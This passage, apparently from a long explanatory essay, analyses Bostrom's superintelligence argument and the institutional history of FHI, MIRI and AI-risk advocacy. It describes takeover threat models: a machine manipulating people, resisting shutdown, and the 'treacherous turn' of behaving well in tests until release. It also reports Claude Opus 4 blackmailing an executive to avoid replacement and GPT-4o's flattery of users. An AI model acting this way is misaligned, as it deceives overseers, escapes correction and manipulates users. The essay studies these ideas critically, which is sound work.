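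Bostrom's reason for haste, as in 2002, was that superintelligence could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round. Suppose that each carries a 20% risk of extinction. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 36%. The argument is weaker if time to prepare would make superintelligence much safer. If superintelligence carried a 50% risk today and nanotechnology still carried 20%, waiting would lower the total risk as long as the extra time brought the risk from superintelligence below 37.5%.

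*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), published in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*, defines the two theses about goals on which *Superintelligence* relies. It does not predict when superintelligence will arrive or discuss hopes for what it might bring.

### How one machine could get ahead of everyone

The book describes several routes to superintelligence. Engineers might program or train a machine, or copy a human brain onto a computer. People might also improve their own brains biologically, connect them to computers, or organise themselves into better networks. Having several routes makes it more likely that at least one will work, as Vinge had argued in 1993. Bostrom thought machines would eventually surpass brains whichever route succeeded first, because the physical limits of computers are far higher.

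He called the step from human level to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or longer, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Its speed depends on a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the machine does most of the work itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence doubles, the machine improves by the same amount each year, and if recalcitrance halves each time, growth is hyperbolic. The formula makes the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky easier to state, but settling it would require measurements of recalcitrance.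 Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the second project reaches each stage six months later and remains a serious rival. If it lasts a week, the first project completes its takeoff before the second begins. Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a power that has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world.

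In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview with his publisher, Oxford University Press, Bostrom suggested that a machine without a body could act by manipulating people into doing things for it or giving it access to technology. He doubted that people could switch it off, since it would expect them to try.

### What such a machine would want

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A reader of the interview used the word differently when objecting that no superhuman intelligence would maximise paperclips, because that is not an intelligent goal. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his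 future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

The thesis could therefore hold even if moral truths exist and every fully rational being would act on them. A machine might plan very well but lack whatever else full rationality requires. Bostrom allowed for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

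The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008 and called these aims "drives". Bostrom disliked the word because most people have good reasons to fill in a tax return but feel no drive to do it. He named five such aims and gave qualifications for each.

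| Aim | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal would do the work |
| Keeping its final goal | A future self with another goal would not pursue this one | Others will only make deals with it if it changes |
| Greater intelligence | It makes better decisions | It can rely on good advice, or thinking costs too much |
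| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals already own them |

In 2003, Bostrom had given a reassuring account of why a superintelligence would keep its goals. He compared a friendly one to a true friend, who would never choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. But the same reasoning implies that a machine with a bad goal would resist its makers' attempts to correct it.

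Even a machine with a modest goal could use unlimited resources. In a note to the 2012 paper, Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might be 99% sure that all 32 meet the specification. Another inspection raises this to 99.9%, and a third to 99.99%. Each gain is smaller than the last, but if checking has no downside for the machine and nothing else would serve its goal better, it never has a reason to stop. The argument assumes that the machine maximises its expected success. If its goal required only 99% certainty, or penalised using resources, it would soon stop.

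### The paperclip example, step by step

The whole argument can be followed through the case of a company that wants more paperclips.

| What happens | Premise used | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The company builds a machine as good at designing machines as its engineers | At least one route works | All the routes are too hard |
| The machine improves itself far beyond human level within days | Fast takeoff | Each improvement is much harder than the last |
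| No company or government can resist it | Decisive strategic advantage | Rivals keep up, or acting in the world takes too long |
| It understands what its owners meant and still wants only paperclips | Orthogonality | Great intelligence always brings good goals |
| It protects itself and gathers all the matter it can | Instrumental convergence | Its goal includes limits |
| It uses up what people need to live, and they die | All of these together | Its goal includes human welfare |

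Orthogonality and instrumental convergence explain why a machine might try to take control, and the takeoff and strategic advantage explain how it could succeed. A critic who expects many machines to develop slowly and in parallel can accept everything Bostrom says about motives and still expect people to keep some control. The example also shows only what would follow if a machine had the goal it assumes, not how likely a machine is to have such a goal.

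*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise reconstruction of the argument, concludes only that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of one. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued for the much stronger conclusion that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

Bostrom argued that testing a machine before releasing it may not reveal that it is dangerous, because of what he called the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he imagines years in which cars and drones become safer as their software becomes more intelligent, so that people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. A more general AI then behaves perfectly in its tests because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released, and it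 acts on its real goal only when nobody can stop it.

The machine need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom also describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it does so by being helpful, charming and profitable. Then it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

If safe and treacherous machines both pass a test every time, testers learn nothing from a pass. This is a strong objection to relying on behaviour alone, but it also means that no record of good behaviour could count against Bostrom's fear. Other evidence could, because less capable machines would probably hide their aims badly before more capable ones hid them well, and researchers might learn to read a machine's plans from its inner workings.

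### What survived from the mailing list

On the list, Bostrom could not think why anyone would build a machine devoted to park benches. By 2012 his answer was that simple goals like this would be easier to program than human values, so someone could build such a machine without wanting one.

Bostrom had also become more careful about dates, and the book gives none of its own for human-level AI. He observed that people had kept expecting it in about twenty years ever since the 1940s. He thought twenty years suited forecasters because it is soon enough to get attention and about as long as the rest of a typical forecaster's career.

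Much of the older picture remained, including uploading as one of the routes to superintelligence. The 2012 paper cites Alexander Chislenko, whose free market of minds had appeared on the list, for the idea that software minds might swap memories and skills until they were more like a soup than a society of separate persons. The paper also describes self-copying probes spreading in all directions at a fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

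In 1998 Bostrom listed expansion into space as one of the few things that could be predicted about superintelligence. In 2012 he used it to explain why a machine with a trivial goal might try to acquire unlimited resources. A machine that took over only the Earth's farmland and power stations could also kill people, so the danger to them does not depend on expansion into space. In Superintelligence, the vast future matters mainly as something humanity could lose. A reader who is not persuaded by Bostrom's moral case for future generations can still object to the deaths of everyone now alive.

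### What experts expected

The book's discussion of dates drew on a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when they expected a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). The table gives the median year by which each group expected such a machine with a probability of 10%, 50% and 90%.

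| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall response rate was 31%, as AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* also notes. More than two in five answers came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who had already chosen to work on the idea or at least hear about it. Their answers brought the combined median forward to 2040, ten years earlier than the median for the most cited researchers. The invitation said that Bostrom would use the results in his book, and urged people who thought the exercise misguided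 to answer anyway.

The respondents gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of human-level machines, but only a 10% chance that it would follow within two. The most cited researchers put these chances at 50% and 5%. The survey therefore gave little support to the idea of a fast takeoff. Bostrom thought the respondents underestimated both the chance that human-level AI would not arrive until after 2075 and the chance that superintelligence would follow soon after it. He warned that the samples were small and possibly biased, and concluded only that the subject deserved a closer look.

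Later surveys asked about more demanding milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Asked instead about the automation of every occupation, they gave a median of 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same outcome, so the 69-year gap shows how unsettled these opinions are.

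In the most recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. Assuming that it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050, which implies a chance of only about 40% by that year. But the panel's standard was much higher than Müller and Bostrom's, since the machine had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median dates of 2040, 2047 and 2050 therefore don't show that experts have become more pessimistic about AI.

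The experts also disagree widely about narrower questions. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave a 30% chance.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Bostrom compared progress in AI to a train that passes through "Humanville Station" without slowing down. The comparison suggests that mice, people and superintelligences sit at different points on a single scale of intelligence. In practice, the abilities of AI systems have developed unevenly. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before they could reliably recognise the objects in a photograph.

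The book contains a fairly clear test of the single-line view. Bostrom reported that many people thought understanding language was an "AI-complete" problem, meaning that a machine that understood language as well as an adult could also do everything else human intelligence can do, or would be a very short step from it. Chatbots have conversed fluently since about 2022, but the remaining step has not been very short. For example, the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed to produce acceptable research. A defender could answer that fluent conversation does not amount to full understanding, which would preserve the claim but make it harder to test.

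Bostrom's argument about danger doesn't require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. A machine that was good enough at research, persuasion, computer hacking and planning could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if it was bad at raising children. Uneven abilities matter more for how quickly the danger arrives. If machines reach human level in one skill after another, over years, people get warnings and can use the early systems to prepare for the later ones. That would be hard to reconcile with a takeoff lasting days, but it is compatible with a slower one that is still dangerous.

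### From possible goals to likely ones

In the Oxford University Press interview, Bostrom said that most final goals an AI might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if it were powerful enough to achieve them fully. Suppose that this is true of 999 goals out of every 1,000. If engineers picked a goal blindly, disaster would be almost certain. If they gave the machine a safe goal nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise, the risk would be about 10%. It would still be about 10% if half of all possible goals were safe but engineers failed twice as often. The risk is the share of bad goals multiplied by how often engineers fail, so it can't be estimated from the share of bad goals alone.

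Bostrom wrote in a note that orthogonality makes almost any combination of intelligence and goal logically possible, but does not make it easy to give a machine a particular goal. His argument about which goals are likely also relied on his claim that simple goals are easier to build. A programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines of code, but nobody has managed to write down everything people value.

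This was a reasonable argument about machines whose programmers write their goals explicitly. Language models learn from human writing, and they acquire a working knowledge of kindness, promises and embarrassment from it. Nobody knows how to train one to care only about the digits of pi. With present methods, human-like behaviour seems easier to produce than Bostrom's simple goals.

Defenders of the argument reply that behaviour is not the same as a goal. A machine can understand what people value, as Bostrom's happiness machine does, and use that knowledge to pursue a different goal. The reply is correct, but it only shows that language models might have dangerous goals. To show that they probably do, someone has to explain why training would produce such goals, or find them in real models.

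### Designed agents and trained language models

In 2003 Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a definite, explicit structure of goals and a clearly identified top goal would protect that goal. Readers of his later work easily miss the condition about goal structure. He added that humans lack such a structure because their drives compete and change with their circumstances, and he recommended building a superintelligence that has one because its goals would be stable.

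AI companies did not follow this recommendation. They first train a language model to predict text, then usually adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. According to Ough, two researchers who had spent time at Bostrom's institute, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, helped create the method. The resulting model has no written top goal. It can play a lawyer in one conversation and a pirate in the next, which makes it look more like the human case than the case of an AI with an explicit goal.

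Training on approval does produce a mild version of the problem with the happy sponsor. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, and partly blamed the weight it had given to their short-term feedback. Users had rewarded answers that pleased them, so the model learned to flatter. But users noticed within days, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. Bostrom's scenario requires a system that can hide the problem or prevent people from correcting it.

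*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) also bears on instrumental convergence. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to e-mail at invented firms. In one scenario, a model read that an executive was about to have it replaced and that he was having an affair. In one version of this test, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, although nobody had asked it to protect itself. Bostrom predicted this kind of behaviour, though nobody had designed this model to maximise anything.

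The evidence is weaker than it appears from the percentage. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid being replaced. Language models are also trained on many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and this one may have been imitating them. An imitated motive can still cause harm, but it would not show that the model had worked out that it needed to survive in order to achieve a lasting goal. Such a motive might also be easier to remove by changing the model's instructions or training.

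Language models may also come to resemble Bostrom's agent more closely. Companies now train them to carry out long tasks with little supervision, which rewards persistence, finding ways around obstacles and acquiring whatever the task requires. Researchers can study existing models to see whether this training also produces a goal that lasts from one task to the next, which nobody could do when Bostrom published his book.

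## University institutes, new names and acceptance by AI researchers

In 1998 Bostrom stated the main premises of the argument about dangerous AI on a mailing list, and hardly anyone outside the list noticed. In January 2015 many of the best-known AI researchers signed an open letter about making AI safe, and a member of Bostrom's Oxford institute had helped write the accompanying research plan. Between those dates the argument had become more careful, its supporters had found university posts and changed their vocabulary, and AI had improved a great deal.

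### Transhumanism in bioethics

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Bostrom wrote that they had wanted a "more mature and academically respectable form of transhumanism". They hoped to attract people of every political view and to shed the cultishness that critics had seen in earlier groups, most obviously the libertarian Extropians. The association published a declaration of principles and the FAQ, and started a peer-reviewed journal. But publishing its own journal did not mean it had persuaded anyone else, and the association, which renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008, remained a club of enthusiasts.

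Bioethics offered transhumanists a better way into academia. By the early 2000s, cloning and the mapping of the human genome had made altering human beings an active academic subject, with journals, grants and determined opponents. One of the most prominent opponents was Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and Fukuyama chose transhumanism.

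Fukuyama's main argument was that changing human nature could undermine equality. People differ in intelligence, strength and looks, but liberal societies give them equal rights in the belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters more than those differences. If some people altered that essence in themselves, they might claim greater rights than everyone else, and the poor could not afford to follow them. Fukuyama also thought that human virtues and faults are linked, so trying to remove a fault might destroy something good. People who never felt jealousy, for example, would never feel love either.

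Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (*Bioethics*, 2005) that both humans and posthumans could have dignity, and that societies could extend rights to all who needed them, whether "flesh or silicon". This answers the claim about essence well, since a chess champion and a person with severe dementia already have the same basic rights despite very unequal abilities. The argument is less reassuring as a forecast, because beings with far greater abilities might refuse to treat anyone else as an equal. Bostrom's later work on superintelligence is largely about that possibility.

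In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy. Many people object to a safe drug that would raise everyone's intelligence. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. If they think that would be bad too, they are claiming that human intelligence happens to be at or very near the best possible level, and they need to explain why. If they can't, they may simply prefer whatever already exists, which psychologists call status quo bias.

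A critic might answer that any large change is costly or risky, in either direction. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second test, in which a chemical is about to enter the water supply and make everyone slightly less intelligent. Doctors can offset the loss with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and most people would want it. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were originally unless doctors reverse the treatment. Few people would want it reversed. Anyone who agrees has accepted that a higher level of intelligence would be better than the original one, and can object only to the cost or risk of getting there.

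The reversal test shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the question. A doctor can explain why a body temperature well above or below 37 °C is harmful, and a critic of a particular enhancement may be able to give a similar explanation. Bostrom and Ord's argument mattered for the standing of transhumanism because it supported one of the movement's conclusions without requiring readers to share transhumanists' hopes. Philosophers with no interest in cryonics or uploading could discuss the test as a point about reasoning.

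### An Oxford institute and its change of subject

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with money from James Martin, a computer entrepreneur who had become a writer on the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. Staff liked to say that Bostrom had won Martin over at a dinner by explaining existential risk to him, but Ough could not confirm the story, and Bostrom remembers no single turning point. Academic funders usually prefer a subject that already has prestige, a track record and a home discipline. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's own history, FHI began with none of these, so it needed a donor who did not require them.

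Enhancement was the respectable part of the programme, and it came first. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded an FHI project on the ethics of enhancement. The institute's staff felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, sometimes on less relevant topics to bring in money, and they produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Existential risk was a second interest, and in 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks where Yudkowsky, who had no degree, spoke alongside academics. He and Bostrom later co-wrote a chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook.

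The goals on the institute's website gradually became less transhumanist. In 2005 the institute aimed to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". By 2008 its mission was to apply excellent scholarship to "big picture questions for humanity", which Sandberg calls blander. In 2017 it was to ensure "a long flourishing future".

By about 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement, because AI and existential risk seemed more urgent and the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk. It hired its first two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Many AI researchers doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI's staff began to publish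 at AI conferences, where those researchers would judge their work by the usual standards.

Funding grew sharply after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. The table lists the main sums that Sandberg reports.

| Source | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2014 | £2.5 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
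| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | mid-2010s | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave more than three times as much as Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors combined. It was already close to effective altruism, so its grants show how strongly one sympathetic donor believed in the work. The smaller European grant is better evidence of academic standing, because academics with no stake in the movement award such grants in open competition.

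Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff. Its members had spoken to the British parliament, the European Parliament and the United Nations. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord's *The Precipice* in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

### The quarrel with the philosophy faculty

FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and in 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. Much of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent. FHI's AI governance group, by then its largest team, left the university in 2021 and continued as an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

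Sandberg describes the institute's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator had to read and write 308 e-mails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. After Pablo (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, posted extracts from Sandberg's history on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carrick Flynn identified himself there as the administrator. Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Jan Kulveit told Ough that he had led a successful forecasting project in the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it worldwide. A donor offered the money, but the university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

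Former insiders also blamed Bostrom. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years as a senior member of staff, guessed on the forum that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship contributed most to the outcome, though he added that the breakdown had not been one-sided in his time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The institute annoyed Oxford in small ways, such as letting staff travel without risk assessments, and in at least one large way, by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious missteps in communicating with the rest of Oxford.

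These accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. FHI moved fast and avoided paperwork, but it belonged to a slow faculty that depended on paperwork, and the mismatch became harder to tolerate as FHI grew. Ó hÉigeartaigh left before the freeze, so his evidence is strongest on how the trouble began. Nobody outside the faculty has explained why it took such a drastic step in 2020. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a report on Daily Nous, the philosophy profession's main news blog, attributed the closure to the faculty's decisions but had no explanation from the faculty.

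Oxford's statement thanked the institute for its "important contribution to this emerging field" but gave no specific reason for closing it. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the decision had nothing to do with a racist e-mail he had written in 1996. In 2023, the university had suspended him over the e-mail and then cleared him.

The closure is therefore poor evidence about whether Oxford's philosophers found the arguments convincing. Ough has only indirect testimony about this. A don from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. Niel Bowerman, once its assistant director, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, thought that much of its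 work was of low quality. She objected in particular that it treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks, when the same institutions and incentives might be increasing all three.

Two further facts suggest that philosophers accepted FHI's questions more readily than they accepted FHI itself. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on the long-run future but mainly through conventional academic papers, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted FHI. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the philosophy faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI, with entirely different staff. Academic philosophers had accepted the subject, at least when people wrote about it in the usual way, but they did not regard it as one of their central problems. By 2024 most of the researchers and money were elsewhere.

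The institute's protection of its staff also had a drawback. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described on its closing page how it had tried to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures, which include having to answer colleagues who think you are wrong. Sandberg conceded, in a reflection that Pablo quoted on the forum, that FHI may have developed a shared picture of the future that needed "more constant challenge".

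### Giving up the word "singularity"

Yudkowsky's organisation had a harder problem, since "Singularity" was in its name. The Singularity Institute had run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, since 2006. In December 2012 it handed the conference over to Singularity University, a training organisation that Ray Kurzweil had co-founded to teach executives about fast-improving technologies. At the end of January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the deal, so that nobody would confuse the two organisations.

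The choice of the new name had more to do with standing. In the institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also said the name should be general because an organisation's work can change. The announcement cited the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute, whose names commit them to no particular view. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a website that prominently displayed the institute's research and research advisers. It also described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the teaching of reasoning.

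The institute did not give a change of mind as a reason for its new name. Its mission was still to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion. Under the deal, the people who mainly believed in accelerating change kept the word "singularity" and its conference, while the people who mainly feared superintelligence continued under an academic-sounding name.

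Recruitment changed along with the names. Sandberg, who has belonged to most of the groups in this history, wrote that "1990s transhumanism begat rationalism that begat effective altruism", and that the later movements attracted many people who would otherwise have become transhumanists. A student who worried about AI in 2015 could join an effective altruism group without having heard of *Extropy*.

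### From a sceptical panel to an open letter

AI researchers had mostly ignored these ideas. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked some two dozen of them to consider the long-term future of their field. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Their report that August recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. They did want more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so that fewer would behave unexpectedly. Horvitz's objections to the idea of a singularity at that time were partly to its transhumanist associations. He told the *New York Times* that some technologists were offering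 almost religious visions, which reminded him of the Rapture.

Open support from well-known scientists came in 2014. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues wrote in the *Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They complained that hardly anyone studied the problem seriously apart from a few small non-profit institutes, including FHI and MIRI. One of the colleagues was Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook from which most students learn AI. His opinion on this subject counted for more than Hawking's, though the press was most interested in Hawking. In August Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates praised the book too, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI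 risk, as Ough reports. None of these three was an AI researcher, though all had money or influence in the industry.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought together AI researchers, company leaders and people from FHI and MIRI in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, who had sat on the 2009 panel and was by then AAAI's president. Musk gave $10 million for the research. The first round of grants totalled about $7 million, and roughly a quarter of that went to FHI's researchers.

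The letter committed its signers to very little. It did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and its key sentence was that AI systems "must do what we want them to do", which nobody building AI would deny. An attached list of research priorities by Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey went further, including the control of very capable systems and the possibility of an intelligence explosion alongside self-driving cars and unemployment. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, signed the letter and has since become one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human existence. In the same year Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The letter made AI safety a normal research topic, but it did not show that its signers shared Bostrom's fears.

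Two years later, at a second conference, held at Asilomar, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers endorsed 23 principles. One of them was that people should plan for "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. AI researchers were now willing to sign a text that used the philosophers' vocabulary, though someone who thought the expected impact was tiny could also agree with that principle.

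In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with them, did not. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Critics suspected these three of advertising the power of their own products, or of inviting regulation that would burden smaller rivals. That suspicion could not plausibly extend to Hinton, who had left Google that month so that he could speak freely.

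"Global priority" had also been in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, but the 2023 statement leaves out his moral argument about future generations. It names only extinction and gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so people could agree with it simply because they did not want to die.

### Arguments and machines

The arguments alone cannot explain when AI researchers began to listen. Vinge had published the main dangers in 1993, and an academic publisher had printed Yudkowsky's three claims by 2008, a year before the Asilomar panel said it was sceptical. The first wave of support, in 2014 and 2015, followed a run of successes in machine learning. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group beat all its rivals at recognising objects in photographs, and early in 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose programs had learned to play Atari games from the screen alone. The second wave began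 within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

In Hinton's case, the influence of Bostrom's arguments is unusually easy to separate from that of progress in AI. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, describes a conversation between the two men at a meeting in London. Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he worked on it, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He had heard the argument from its best-known advocate and carried on. He brought his estimate forward only after the release of GPT-4, giving a range of five to twenty years in May 2023, without much confidence. He said that the performance of large language models had changed his mind.

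Katja Grace, who began the research project AI Impacts with colleagues at FHI, and her collaborators surveyed researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences about the long-run effects of human-level AI. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Between the last two surveys, the median date for machines that could outdo people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Progress in AI seems to have changed how soon the typical researcher expected the danger far more than how large they thought it was. The figures are uncertain, since most of those asked did not answer and many people say 5% when they mean "unlikely but possible". But they undermine the idea that most AI researchers used to think the danger absurd and later changed their minds, because the median estimate was already 5% in 2016.

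Progress in machine learning determined when people paid attention to AI risk, but it did not supply the content of the concern, which philosophers influenced a good deal. When Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 and IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the public was impressed, but no group of scientists warned of extinction. Researchers who became alarmed after 2012 could draw on a worked-out account, already in the literature, of why a capable machine might resist correction, and on institutes that could organise a meeting. Most of the wording of the later principles and statements came from that literature.

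The two causes are also connected, because some of the people who produced the progress had taken part in the earlier discussion. Shane Legg had argued with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias before he co-founded DeepMind, and he and Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, after both had praised Bostrom's book, and they presented it as a safer alternative to leaving the technology to Google. Ough suggests that chief executives like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This can't be tested, but if he is right, some of the progress that frightened researchers in 2023 resulted from the warnings.

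### The old words in official use

By the time the early institutes had renamed themselves or closed, companies and governments had begun to use the terms those institutes had given up. In June 2025 Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Yudkowsky had used "event horizon" to mean the prediction limit, but Altman went on to predict systems with original insights in 2026 and robots doing useful work in the real world in 2027. He described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of self-improvement, and expected people to get used to each wonder in turn. Of the three old claims, his essay mainly keeps the modest form of accelerating change. It also includes a mild version of the intelligence explosion, but drops the prediction limit. By 2026 he was saying that the world was already in the singularity.

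Musk used the word "Singularity" even more loosely. In January 2026 he wrote on X that "we have entered the Singularity", in reply to a software founder who had said how much programming he had done over the Christmas break. Used this way, the word no longer refers to anything that Vinge, Good or Kurzweil predicted.

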